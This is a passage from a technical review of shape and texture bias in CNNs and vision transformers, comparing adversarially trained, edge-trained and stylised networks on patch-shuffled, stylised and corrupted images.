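| Saturation 1024, Tiny ImageNet | 1.93% | 2.65% | 33.96% |
| Low-pass filter | 15.8% | 14.5% | 71.1% |
| High-pass filter | 16.5% | 17.6% | 3.6% |
| Random filter | 73.5% | 62.2% | 73.4% |

These effects are much larger than those on stylised pictures, and the underfitted network shows almost none of them. On saturated pictures, unlike stylised ones, the score rose steadily with the strength of the attack used in training, from 34.80% at an ℓ∞ limit of 1 to 51.91% at a limit of 8 on Caltech-256. Below saturation level 2 the advantage largely disappeared, since all the networks lost accuracy to a similar degree.

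Zhang and Zhu interpret the filter results as further evidence for shape, reasoning that texture is mostly high-frequency and shape mostly low-frequency. This is only partly right, because a blurred picture keeps patches of colour and the general pattern of light and dark as well as an object's rough outline. A high-pass picture loses the colour patches and the light-dark pattern but keeps many contours, like a line drawing. A network that used contours as such should be able to use some of these, yet the adversarially trained network scored only 3.6%. It is safer to say that adversarial training makes networks rely on coarse structure, which includes the global outline.

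Reliance on coarse structure would also explain why the two scores move in opposite directions. Shuffling breaks up any pattern of light and dark wider than a tile, while stylisation changes fine detail more than layout. The network could produce both results without representing an object's outline.

The researchers also computed salience maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the network's confidence in a class, and averaged them over 100 noisy copies of each picture. Adversarially trained networks had sparser maps that concentrated on contours, even in stylised pictures, while ordinary networks had noisy maps. A network trained against attacks that shift and bend the picture, instead of changing pixel values, had maps much like those of an ordinary network. The effect on the maps therefore depends on the kind of attack used in training. This fits the coarse-structure account,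 since small pixel changes mostly corrupt fine detail.

### The same opposite movement without adversarial training

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Defective Convolutional Networks*, produced a similar pattern by changing the network instead of its training pictures. In a defective convolutional layer, a fixed, randomly chosen set of positions in each feature map outputs zero during training and testing. They used these layers near the input, kept 10% of the positions active, and trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They reasoned that the gaps would disrupt fine texture, while the remaining positions could still pass on shape.

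They compared five architectures with their defective versions, testing each pair on pictures that both networks classified correctly when clean.

| Architecture | 4 × 4 shuffle, standard | 4 × 4 shuffle, defective | Stylised, standard | Stylised, defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.36% | 56.91% | 15.33% | 20.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 87.34% | 65.87% | 15.12% | 21.16% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.87% | 47.82% | 15.53% | 19.09% |
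| SENet-18 | 75.57% | 46.94% | 15.83% | 18.79% |
| VGG-19 | 81.58% | 71.85% | 6.17% | 13.98% |

All five defective networks did worse on shuffled pictures, at every grid size, and better on stylised ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that the networks rely less on texture and more on shape, but the experiment did not include an underfitted network as a control. On CIFAR-10, keeping 10% of the positions lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 95.33% to 87.68%. If something similar happened on ImageNet, part of the drop on shuffled pictures may again reflect a weaker network.

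Larger losses on shuffled pictures also didn't reliably come with larger gains on stylised ones. VGG-19 had the smallest loss on the 4 × 4 shuffle (10 points) and the largest gain on stylised pictures (8 points), while DenseNet-121 lost 38 points and gained 4. If both changes came from a single shift towards shape, they should tend to grow together. Five architectures are too few to settle this, but the figures suggest that the two tests partly measure different things.

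The two scores need not move in opposite directions. *The Shape of Events* found that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet had about the same accuracy as an ordinary one on shuffled pictures at every grid size, and also on pictures whose tiles were rotated in place. Training on stylised pictures made the network prefer shape in cue-conflict images but did not make it more dependent on an intact layout.

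### Repeating the tests on ImageNet

Zhang and Zhu's datasets were small, and their networks started from weights trained on ordinary photographs. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) adversarially trained three architectures on all of ImageNet, using PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 3. They tested each network and its ordinary counterpart on pictures that both classified correctly. In the table, each arrow goes from the ordinary network's score to the adversarially trained network's score. The shuffled scores are averages over the 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids.

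| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, all pictures | 56.5% → 39.8% | 69.8% → 43.6% | 76.1% → 57.9% |
| Shape bias | 26.4% → 65.3% | 25.1% → 65.6% | 22.2% → 70.4% |
| Shuffled | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |
| Stylised | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |
| Silhouettes | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |

Shape bias rose sharply in all three networks, and accuracy on shuffled pictures fell by about 40% to 50%. Chen and colleagues write that the adversarially trained networks did better on every kind of picture with its texture removed, but GoogLeNet's score on stylised pictures fell slightly. These experiments also lacked an underfitted control, even though GoogLeNet lost 26 points of clean accuracy, so they cannot show how much of the shuffling loss comes from adversarial training itself.

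Chen and colleagues also examined the networks' internal units with Network Dissection, which compares the image regions where a unit responds with regions that people have labelled as objects, parts, colours, textures and other concepts. After adversarial training, GoogLeNet had 34% more texture detectors and 102% more colour detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. This is surprising for a network that classifies mostly by shape. When the researchers switched off AlexNet's units one at a time, they found that units labelled as texture detectors also mattered for shape-based classifications. The filters in the adversarially trained networks were mostly smoother, which would block fine noise. These findings fit a network built from simple, coarse features better than one that has learned to represent whole objects.

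Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, tested more attack strengths and included transformers as well as CNNs. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of 4 raised the share of cue-conflict images that ResNet-50 labelled by shape from 17.4% to 43.1%, and its accuracy on stylised pictures from 34.4% to 43.3%. In XCiT-S12, a vision transformer of similar size, the shape share rose from 25.6% to 46.8%, but accuracy on stylised pictures fell from 57.8% to 48.8%.

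Gavrikov and colleagues explain the cue-conflict result much as the filter experiments suggest. Attacks work largely by altering fine detail, so training against them makes networks less sensitive to high frequencies and more dependent on low ones. The researchers say this does not explain the fall in the transformer's stylised score. Greater reliance on shape also does not explain why, in their tests, adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on low-contrast pictures from 83.6% to about 30%, since reducing contrast leaves an object's shape in place.

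### Whether the shape explanation has held

Later researchers have confirmed most of Zhang and Zhu's measurements for CNNs but have weakened the evidence that adversarial training improves the use of shape. In 2025, Doshi and colleagues tested networks on pairs of pictures made from the same sixteen tiles in different arrangements, counting a pair as correct only if the network named both objects. Stronger adversarial training raised shape bias on the cue-conflict images but did not change the score on these pairs, which should have improved if the networks had learned to use the arrangement of parts.

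In 2026, Kim and colleagues compared twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s with an ordinary one. On cue-conflict images, the adversarially trained networks showed a stronger preference for shape (p = 0.00005), and the increase was larger than for training methods designed to encourage shape. On REFINED-BIAS, which shows each cue separately, their preference did not differ significantly from the ordinary network's (p = 0.49), and they recognised neither cue better. Kim and colleagues conclude that the cue-conflict result is misleading.

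However, their test may be unfair to adversarially trained networks, because its shape images are line drawings, and thin lines consist largely of the high frequencies that these networks ignore. Gavrikov and colleagues' results support this, since adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit of 3 raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 48.1% to 60.6% on silhouettes but only from 23.8% to 25.6% on edge drawings. The silhouette result is good evidence that these networks recognise filled outlines better than ordinary CNNs do, an advantage that REFINED-BIAS would miss. It is also compatible with Doshi and colleagues' finding, because a network can match a coarse outline to a class without representing how the object's parts fit together.

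## Networks trained on edge maps

Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) resist noise better, and attributed this to their greater reliance on shape. Researchers still repeat this explanation. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) links high shape bias to robustness on unfamiliar data, and *ODF-Net* (2026) cites stylised training as a way to increase both shape bias and robustness. If the explanation is right, any training that makes a network rely more on shape should also help it with noisy, blurred or foggy pictures. In 2021, Mummadi and colleagues tested this by training networks on edge maps, which keep an object's contours and remove its texture.

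### Five kinds of training picture

The researchers ran a CNN-based edge detector over photographs from 20 ImageNet classes and turned its output into pure black and white. They made four other kinds of training picture from the same photographs:

- stylised pictures, made as in SIN
- stylised edge maps, which are contours with a painting's colours and brushwork
- blends, which average a stylised edge map with the original photograph
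- photographs stylised with other photographs instead of paintings

A ResNet-18 trained for 75 epochs on one kind of picture, then for 75 more on a mixture of those pictures and ordinary photographs. Another network trained first on edge maps, then on stylised pictures and photographs. A comparison network trained only on photographs. The networks had nearly equal clean accuracy, so clean accuracy cannot explain the other differences between them.

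In the second stage, errors on edge maps counted a hundredth as much as errors on photographs, because a larger weight lowered accuracy on photographs. The edge-trained network still learned to recognise objects from contours, classifying 77.9% of edge maps correctly, compared with 18.5% for the network trained only on photographs and 48.6% for the one trained on stylised pictures.

Mummadi and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary photographs with *style randomisation*, which applies the AdaIN formula inside the network but gives each feature map a random mean and spread instead of a painting's. Style randomisation lowered the photograph-only baseline's accuracy on 4 × 4 shuffles from 67.2% to 42.0% and raised its number of shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 86.

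### The two distortions agree on the order

The table compares five networks, all with style randomisation. The shuffling scores cover only the pictures that all five classified correctly when clean.

| Training pictures | 2 × 2 shuffle | 4 × 4 shuffle | 8 × 8 shuffle | Shape answers out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.57% | 41.93% | 31.21% | 86 |
| Stylised | 75.78% | 35.56% | 18.48% | 156 |
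| Edge maps | 73.29% | 28.42% | 11.18% | 193 |
| Stylised edge maps | 66.77% | 28.73% | 12.89% | 224 |
| Edge maps, then stylised | 71.12% | 23.76% | 10.25% | 234 |

Accuracy on shuffled images is highest for the network trained on photographs, lower for the one trained on stylised pictures and lowest for the one trained on edge maps, at every grid size. The number of shape answers rises in the same order. By both tests, the edge-trained network is therefore the most dependent on shape. The order is the same without style randomisation, but the photograph-only network then differs much more from the other two. On the 4 × 4 shuffle it scored 67.2%, against 38.5% for the stylised network and 34.1% for the edge-trained one.

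The agreement is weaker for other networks. A ResNet-18 with a different type of normalisation gave 151 shape answers after stylised training and 128 after edge training, which makes the stylised network look more shape-based. But the stylised network was also more accurate on 4 × 4 shuffles (47.7% against 39.0%), which suggests the opposite. MobileNetV2, a small CNN designed for phones, shows the same conflict. A DenseNet-121 trained on stylised pictures gave almost three times as many shape answers as one trained only on photographs, yet it was more accurate on 4 × 4 shuffles.

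One likely reason for the conflicts is that style transfer produced both the stylised training pictures and the cue-conflict images. *The Shape of Events* points out that networks trained on SIN are therefore tested on images close to their training data. Edge-trained networks are not, so their shape answers are probably better evidence that training on one kind of shape cue carries over to another.

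### Robustness does not follow the shape scores

Mummadi and colleagues then tested the networks on the ImageNet-C corruptions at five levels of severity. The next table gives mean accuracy on the corrupted pictures, and the number of shape and texture answers on the 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture classes were both among the 20.

| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
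|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.69% |
| Blend of photograph and stylised edge map | 22 | 13 | 78.96% |
| Stylised | 34 | 2 | 77.64% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.01% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.81% |
| Edge maps, then stylised | 62 | 5 | 71.55% |

The edge-trained network gave four times as many shape answers as the photograph-only network and did slightly worse on corrupted pictures. The blend gave only 22 shape answers and had the highest accuracy. The rank correlation between shape answers and corruption accuracy in this table is −0.14 (1 means the two orders match and −1 means one reverses the other), so the number of shape answers is almost no help in predicting robustness here.

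The photograph-only row seems to describe a different network from the one in the shuffling table. Its 39 texture answers match the network without style randomisation, while the version with it gave 20. The gain from stylised training is therefore hard to measure exactly, because the effect of style randomisation alone on the 64.69% figure is unknown. The edge-trained network still compares poorly, since it scored lower even with style randomisation.

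The same pattern appeared in four other architectures. Compared with training on photographs alone, edge training lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures by 0.5 to 7 points, and stylised training raised it by 15 to 20 points.

### Stylisation as data augmentation

In the corruption table, the four networks trained on some form of stylised picture scored between 71.55% and 78.96%, while the other two scored below 65%. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylisation works as strong data augmentation, varying the training pictures so much that the network learns to cope with changes in appearance. On this account, the higher shape bias is a by-product of stylisation rather than the cause of the robustness.

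Photographs worked nearly as well as paintings as the source of style, so the benefit does not require unusual textures. The training pictures blended stylised edge maps with ordinary photographs, and robustness fell when either made up almost all of the blend. The researchers suggest that the best training pictures vary widely in style but still look something like photographs.

However, edge maps are only one form of shape information. Blur weakens edges and noise adds false ones, so a network that relies on thin lines may fail on corrupted pictures. Training on coarse outlines might give a different result. The experiment is good evidence against the general claim that more shape bias brings more robustness, but it does not rule out that other uses of shape could help against corruption.

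### Retuning only the normalisation layers

Adjusting the scale and shift in an ordinary network's normalisation layers greatly improved its accuracy on stylised pictures. Mummadi and colleagues tried the same with corrupted pictures, retuning only these layers on training pictures with one type of corruption and testing the network on new pictures with the same type.

| Corruption | Photographs | Photographs, retuned | Edge maps | Edge maps, retuned |
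|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 61.28% | 82.70% | 67.76% | 80.18% |
| Gaussian blur | 42.96% | 77.30% | 44.48% | 71.74% |
| Frost | 66.62% | 81.02% | 61.04% | 73.70% |
| Pixelation | 78.54% | 87.02% | 70.94% | 74.78% |

Before retuning, the edge-trained network did better on noise and slightly better on blur. After retuning, the network trained only on photographs did better on all four corruptions. Its filters already contained most of what it needed to classify corrupted images, and edge training did not improve on them.

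The experiment shows that a network can become much more robust without learning new features, which weakens the argument that ordinary networks fail on corrupted images because they never learned shape. It does not offer a practical defence, because the retuned networks had seen the corruption they were tested on.

### Shape bias across many networks

Mummadi and colleagues compared a few networks trained in carefully chosen ways. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for the same relationship in 48 existing ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet without extra data but with different methods, including stylised pictures, adversarial training and modern training recipes. Using a single architecture avoids confusing the effects of network design with those of shape bias.

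Gavrikov and Keuper measured shape bias on the cue-conflict images and compared it with accuracy on four groups of tests. The table gives the rank correlations, with a dash where the result was not statistically significant.

| Test pictures | All 48 networks | Adversarially trained | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| Corrupted and unusually hard photographs | −0.53 | −0.91 | – |
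| Sketches, renditions and stylised pictures | – | – | 0.41 |
| Adversarial attacks | 0.47 | – | – |

Networks with a higher shape bias did worse on ordinary photographs, and on corrupted photographs shape bias correlated negatively with performance or not at all. Outside adversarial attacks, the only sign of a benefit is a moderate correlation on sketches, renditions and stylised pictures, among networks without adversarial training.

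The negative correlations do not show that shape bias causes poor accuracy. In the adversarially trained networks, stronger attacks during training change both shape bias and accuracy. The tests also use raw accuracy, which favours networks that are better at everything. Gavrikov and Keuper say that their collection can neither prove nor rule out a causal link, and that their adversarially trained networks are unusually alike because they share nearly all their training settings. Kim and colleagues' doubts about the cue-conflict scores of adversarially trained networks also apply here.

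Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations, such as rotation, fog and brightness changes. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually rose on five style tests, which included sketches and silhouettes, and fell on twelve tests with noise, blur and similar distortions. One of the style tests was the cue-conflict set, with the shape as the correct answer. The researchers also calculated shape bias from these images, so part of the positive trend is built in, but this overlap does not affect the decline on the other twelve tests.

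### The case that shape training helps

The opposing view has better evidence than the original SIN result. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) suggested that texture bias may be a common cause of several weaknesses, including vulnerability to corruption and adversarial attacks. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks can join broken contours into an object. They compared accuracy on drawings made of short line segments, which show the contour's direction, and drawings made of dots, which do not. Across 50 networks, those with a larger advantage for line segments tended to be more accurate on ImageNet-C, with a correlation of 0.671.

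But networks trained on more pictures also had a larger advantage, with a correlation of 0.594 across 1,038 networks. Large training sets may therefore improve contour integration and robustness separately. The networks also differed in architecture, which Gavrikov and Keuper had deliberately held constant.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures that were blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless at first and gradually became clearer, on a schedule based on human vision from birth to age 25. In one version, a ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 34% to 83% and its ordinary accuracy fell by 4.3 points. On severely corrupted pictures, these networks were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones for noise, blur and weather, and three to four times as accurate for losses of image quality.

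These gains are large, but the schedule is also a form of data augmentation. Training with only the blur part improved the network mainly on blur and JPEG compression and hardly at all on noise or weather, as expected if the gains came from augmentation. The contrast part alone raised both shape bias, to 73%, and robustness to most corruptions. Showing the same distortions in random order produced a weaker shape bias, which suggests that the order of training matters for shape. Comparing corruption accuracy under the two orders would help show whether shape bias itself contributes to robustness.

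### When it helps

Shape training seems to help most when the test pictures lack useful texture but have intact edges. In a recent test, *The Shape of Events* trained ResNet-34s on photographs while also teaching them to imitate a second network. The second network had trained either on edge maps or on recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers only changes in brightness and so mostly captures edges.

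| Network | Shape bias | Accuracy on sketches | Points lost to high-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 23.7% | 29.6 |
| Taught from edge maps | 27% | 27.9% | 35.5 |
| Taught from event recordings | 38% | 28.1% | 12.2 |

Both kinds of teaching improved accuracy on sketches, but the network taught from edge maps became more sensitive to noise, much as Mummadi and colleagues would expect. The network taught from event recordings did better than the ordinary one on fog and JPEG compression, which leave the main edges in place. It gained little on blur and did no better on the broadband noise in ImageNet-C, which also disturbs the lower frequencies that carry edges. It did better on mild pixelation but worse on severe pixelation, which breaks up the contours.

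Whether shape bias helps also depends on the kind of object. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, with a version whose filters take in more widely spaced pixels. They relied on earlier work for the claim that this spacing increases shape bias. They trained only a new final layer on each network for each of six small datasets. The wider version scored 3.1 points higher on sketches and 2.1 higher on silhouettes, but its accuracy on dog breeds fell from 71.5% to 45.0%. Many breeds have similar outlines, so a network that loses the detail of their coats has much less to distinguish them by.

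## Vision transformers under shuffling and stylisation

Vision transformers (ViTs) first cut every picture into square patches, so patch-shuffling affects them differently from CNNs. If the edges of the shuffled tiles line up with the edges of these patches, shuffling changes the patches' positions but not their contents. Otherwise, it also puts unrelated fragments of the picture together in the same patch.

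### From a picture to a sequence of tokens

The standard ViT cuts a 224-pixel picture into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. That makes 196 patches of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because each pixel has three colour values. Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *FlexiViT*, describe the next step. The network multiplies the numbers in patch i by learned weights to get a vector e_i, and adds another learned vector, π_i, which depends only on where the patch sits in the grid:

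$$t_i = e_i + \pi_i$$

The sum t_i is a token. Its first term encodes the patch's content, and its second term, the position embedding, encodes the patch's location. The network adds a "class token" to the sequence and passes all the tokens through layers of attention, in which each token's new value is a weighted average over all the tokens. It then computes the label from the class token.

The position embeddings are necessary because attention alone ignores order. If the tokens are the rows of a matrix X, attention computes

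$$A(X) = \mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = XW_Q,\; K = XW_K,\; V = XW_V$$

where the W matrices are learned, d is the length of a token, and the softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) gives a short proof that reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs. Reordering multiplies X by a permutation matrix P, so the scores QKᵀ become PQKᵀPᵀ. The softmax treats every row alike, so P and Pᵀ can move outside it. Pᵀ then cancels the P in front of V, which leaves PA(X). Each token gets the same output as before, in a different row. The class token's output does not change at all, so a ViT without position embeddings must give the same answer for a picture and for any rearrangement of its 196 patches.

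A CNN has no equivalent of this, because some positions of its filters straddle every seam, whatever the grid size.

### When tiles cut through tokens

A k × k shuffle of a 224-pixel image keeps 16-pixel tokens whole only if the tile width is a multiple of 16 pixels, as it is for k = 2, 7 and 14. The common choices k = 4 and k = 8 give tiles 3.5 and 1.75 tokens wide. At k = 4, the tile edges fall at pixels 56, 112 and 168, and only the middle one coincides with a token edge. The other two each cut through one column of tokens, so 12 of the 14 columns contain no seam. The same is true of the rows, so (12/14)², or 73%, of the tokens contain no seam.

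*Semantic-Syntactic Discrepancy in Images (SSDI)* (Tao, Ibrayev and Roy, 2024) reports the accuracy of ViT-B/16 (the "base" size, with 16-pixel patches) on ImageNet pictures shuffled with many tile widths. The table gives the results for shuffles that include every tile, next to the calculated share of seam-free tokens.

| Grid size k | Tile width | Tokens without a seam | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
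| Unshuffled | – | 100% | 81.07% |
| 2 | 112 pixels | 100% | 76.41% |
| 4 | 56 pixels | 73% | 70.39% |
| 7 | 32 pixels | 100% | 62.27% |
| 8 | 28 pixels | 33% | 51.08% |
| 14 | 16 pixels | 100% | 36.98% |
| 16 | 14 pixels | 0% | 4.13% |

Cutting through tokens lowers accuracy sharply. Going from 16-pixel to 14-pixel tiles reduces each tile's area by only 23%, but accuracy falls by 33 points. Going from 32 to 28 pixels reduces the area by the same proportion and lowers accuracy by 11 points. Going from 56 to 32 pixels removes two thirds of each tile's area but lowers accuracy by only 8 points, because the tokens become whole again.

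The same effect appears when only part of the picture is shuffled. Shuffling 196 of the 256 14-pixel tiles disturbs 77% of the picture and reduces accuracy to 8.16%, whereas shuffling all 196 of the 16-pixel tiles disturbs the whole picture but reduces accuracy only to 36.98%. Tao and colleagues say that ResNet-50 behaved like the transformer overall. ResNet-50 is a CNN and has no tokens to cut, so some of the decline on small tiles must come from the loss of detail, but a two-pixel difference in tile size hardly explains a fall of 33 points.

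Token alignment complicates comparisons between ViTs and CNNs. At k = 4, only 18% of a CNN's 33-pixel windows contain no seam, compared with 73% of a ViT's tokens. At k = 14, all 196 of the ViT's tokens are intact, while every CNN window contains a seam. A ViT may therefore beat a CNN on shuffled images partly because the seams damage less of its input, even if both networks rely on the same cues.

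### How much transformers depend on position

In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) shuffled ImageNet validation images on grids of several sizes. DeiT models, which are ViTs trained on ImageNet alone with heavy data augmentation, kept their accuracy better than ResNet-50. The DeiT accuracy curves also peak at the 14 × 14 grid. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to the shuffled patches lining up with the model's input tokens, so that shuffling changes only the patches' positions.

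They also tested a ViT without position embeddings. It did reasonably well on ordinary pictures and tolerated shuffling better than the ViT that had them. By the proof above, shuffling cannot reduce this network's accuracy at k = 2, 7 or 14, so any loss on other grids must come from changes inside the tokens. This makes the network a useful control for the seams. Naseer and colleagues conclude that position embeddings add little information about a picture's structure, and that ViTs tolerate shuffling because attention can change which parts of the picture it uses.

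Shuffling patches has more than a little effect on vision transformers trained with position embeddings. The ViT-B/16 that Tao and colleagues tested lost more than half of its accuracy at k = 14, even though the shuffling left every token intact. *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) also reports that the outputs of ViTs with position embeddings vary dramatically when their patches are shuffled.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, point out that a token-aligned shuffle is equivalent to shuffling the position embeddings and leaving the image unchanged. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that shuffling the position embeddings reduced accuracy from around 80% to between 23% and 32%, which is close to Tao and colleagues' result at k = 14.

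The same study edited only 20 internal features that carry position, near the start of a ViT-B. Replacing a patch's positional features with those of the same patch in another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Replacing them with those of a different patch in the same image lowered it by 25 to 32 points, even though the pixels were unchanged. The intact network classified 54 of the first 64 validation images correctly. It still classified all 54 correctly after the first kind of swap, but only 35 after the second.

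Training without position embeddings reduces accuracy much less than testing with the wrong ones. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), removing them from ViT-B before training lowered its ImageNet accuracy by only 1.6 points. That network would score exactly the same on pictures shuffled at k = 14, which people usually cannot recognise. Patch layout is therefore nearly unnecessary for classifying ImageNet photographs, much as the BagNets had suggested, although a normal ViT still depends on it.

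Damaging the contents of the patches reduced accuracy far more. Swapping 25,000 pairs of pixels, nearly every pixel in a 224×224 image, lowered it by 25.2 points, to 57.2%. However, a ViT without position embeddings can detect more than texture. Its tokens contain local shapes, and because attention compares tokens, the model could in principle identify patches that were originally adjacent by matching contours at their edges.

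Qin and colleagues tested what layout contributes by training a ViT-B/16 only on token-aligned shuffles. On intact ImageNet photographs it reached 79.1%, about 5 points below the same network with normal training. On the drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R it was 17 points worse, a loss of about half the normal network's accuracy. The evidence left inside shuffled patches is thus enough to classify most photographs but transfers poorly to drawings, where fine surface detail is different or missing.

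They then used distorted pictures as negative examples to discourage ViTs from relying on this evidence. In one version, the network was trained to spread its confidence evenly over all classes when each patch of a picture was rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees. ViT-B/16 improved from 50.8% to 52.4% on ImageNet-C and from 20.3% to 21.4% on ImageNet-R. These gains are small, so most of the weakness on drawings must have other causes.

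### Transformers and CNNs on stylised pictures

Stylisation changes the content part e_i of every token but leaves each patch in place, with the correct position embedding π_i. A token-aligned shuffle does the reverse.

Zhang and colleagues compared DeiT models with BiT, a CNN based on ResNet-50. The small DeiT model, DeiT-S, has 22 million parameters, and BiT has 23 million. DeiT-S classified 13.11% of Stylized-ImageNet (SIN) images correctly, and BiT 6.05%. On cue-conflict images, most of the transformers gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers than the CNNs. The same was true of larger transformers compared with smaller ones.

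The transformers' lead may come from their training recipe, since DeiT uses much heavier augmentation than a typical CNN. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues also trained BiT with DeiT's augmentation, and most of the transformers still came out ahead. To test whether attention was responsible, they restricted how far each token's attention could reach in trained transformers. Shape bias fell as the range became shorter. This fits the idea that long-range attention helps a network use shape, but the restriction also makes the network run in a way it wasn't trained to. Hermann and colleagues had found almost no change in shape bias when they replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, so attention alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

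Zhang and colleagues also adapted networks to stylised pictures without using labels. They trained each network to produce features from which a second network could not tell stylised pictures from photographs. DeiT-S's accuracy rose from 13.11% to 27.16%, while BiT's fell from 6.05% to 4.49%. The transformer's features may have contained more usable shape information, but the researchers had also adjusted the training schedule to suit transformers.

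### Larger patches and the shape-bias ratio

Zhang and colleagues found that DeiT-B/32, a transformer with 32-pixel patches, looked more shape-biased than DeiT-B/16, the same design with 16-pixel patches. It gave more shape answers on cue-conflict images and was more accurate on SIN, but less accurate on ordinary photographs. They concluded that larger patches make a network rely less on local texture and more on global features.

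Beyer and colleagues trained a single ViT, FlexiViT, while randomly varying the patch size between 8 and 48 pixels and resizing its patch and position weights to match, so that it can run at any of these sizes. On the cue-conflict images, its shape bias rose with patch size, mainly because it gave fewer texture answers rather than more shape answers. Ordinary ViTs trained with 16- and 30-pixel patches had shape biases similar to FlexiViT's at those sizes.

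Shape bias also rose when Kim and colleagues rounded the weights of ResNets, which made the networks less accurate. Larger patches likewise make a network less accurate overall. A base-size FlexiViT trained on ImageNet scored 85.1% on photographs with 8-pixel patches and 75.0% with 48-pixel patches.

Token size may explain the lost texture. In a base-size ViT, each token is a vector of 768 numbers. A 16-pixel patch also contains 768 numbers, so the token can in principle keep all of them. A 32-pixel patch contains 3,072, so the network has to discard much of the patch in its first step, probably including fine detail.

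Beyer and colleagues' result explains most of the rise in the ratio, but not DeiT-B/32's higher accuracy on SIN, which is not a ratio. A larger patch may help a little on stylised pictures because it averages over more brushstrokes. That would make the network less sensitive to the painted texture but no better at using an object's overall outline.

### Transformers trained on Stylized-ImageNet

Naseer and colleagues also trained DeiT models on SIN. They left out the usual augmentation because it distorted the remaining shape information and made training unstable. DeiT-S reached a shape bias of 93%, close to the 95.9% that Geirhos and colleagues measured for people, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 52.5%. The smaller DeiT-T had a shape bias of 87% and an accuracy of 40.5%. Geirhos and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained on SIN starting from ImageNet weights, had a shape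 bias of 81% and an accuracy of 60.2%.

To recover the lost accuracy, Naseer and colleagues added a "shape token" to the network. During training on photographs and their labels, this token also learned to match the predictions of a SIN-trained ResNet-50.

| Network | Label computed from | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S trained on SIN | Class token | 52.5% | 0.93 |
| DeiT-S with a shape token | Class token | 75.3% | 0.39 |
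| DeiT-S with a shape token | Shape token | 67.7% | 0.47 |

The two tokens in the second network use the same internal features but give different shape biases, so shape bias depends partly on how a network combines its features at the end. Hermann and colleagues' linear classifiers had already suggested this for CNNs. The difference between 0.39 and 0.47 is modest, however, and both are well below 0.93.

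Training on SIN removed the DeiT models' advantage on shuffled pictures, leaving them about as tolerant of shuffling as a SIN-trained ResNet-50, or less so. This is expected if the training made them depend more on global shape. But they were also much weaker networks, and Zhang and Zhu's underfitted control showed that a weak network can lose more accuracy on shuffled pictures without any change in the cues it uses. The missing augmentation could also explain the result, so it is only moderate evidence for a change of cue.

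### Why one texture-to-shape scale is not enough

DeiT-S has a higher shape bias than ResNet-50, and DeiT models also keep more of their accuracy on shuffled pictures. These results do not fit a single scale from texture to shape, on which a network with a higher shape bias would have lower accuracy on shuffled pictures. Zhang and Zhu's adversarially trained CNNs roughly followed that pattern.

The two results are compatible because the "shape" in the cue-conflict images consists largely of contour lines, many of them short enough to fit inside a tile. A network that recognises cats by the contours of their eyes and ears can classify the cat with elephant skin as a cat, and can also recognise a cat in a picture cut into 32-pixel tiles and shuffled. It relies more on shape than on texture, but does not depend much on global shape.

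Transformers also tolerate missing and unfamiliar input unusually well. When Naseer and colleagues blacked out a random half of the patches, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the pictures correctly, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.1%. When they shrank each picture to 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-pixel square, DeiT-S scored 62.9% on average and ResNet-50 about 5%. Both tests favoured the transformer, because the blacked-out patches and the edges of the shrunken pictures lined up with its tokens. When they shifted the blacked-out squares off the token grid, the transformers still did better than ResNet-50, although the largest one, ViT-L, lost much of its accuracy.

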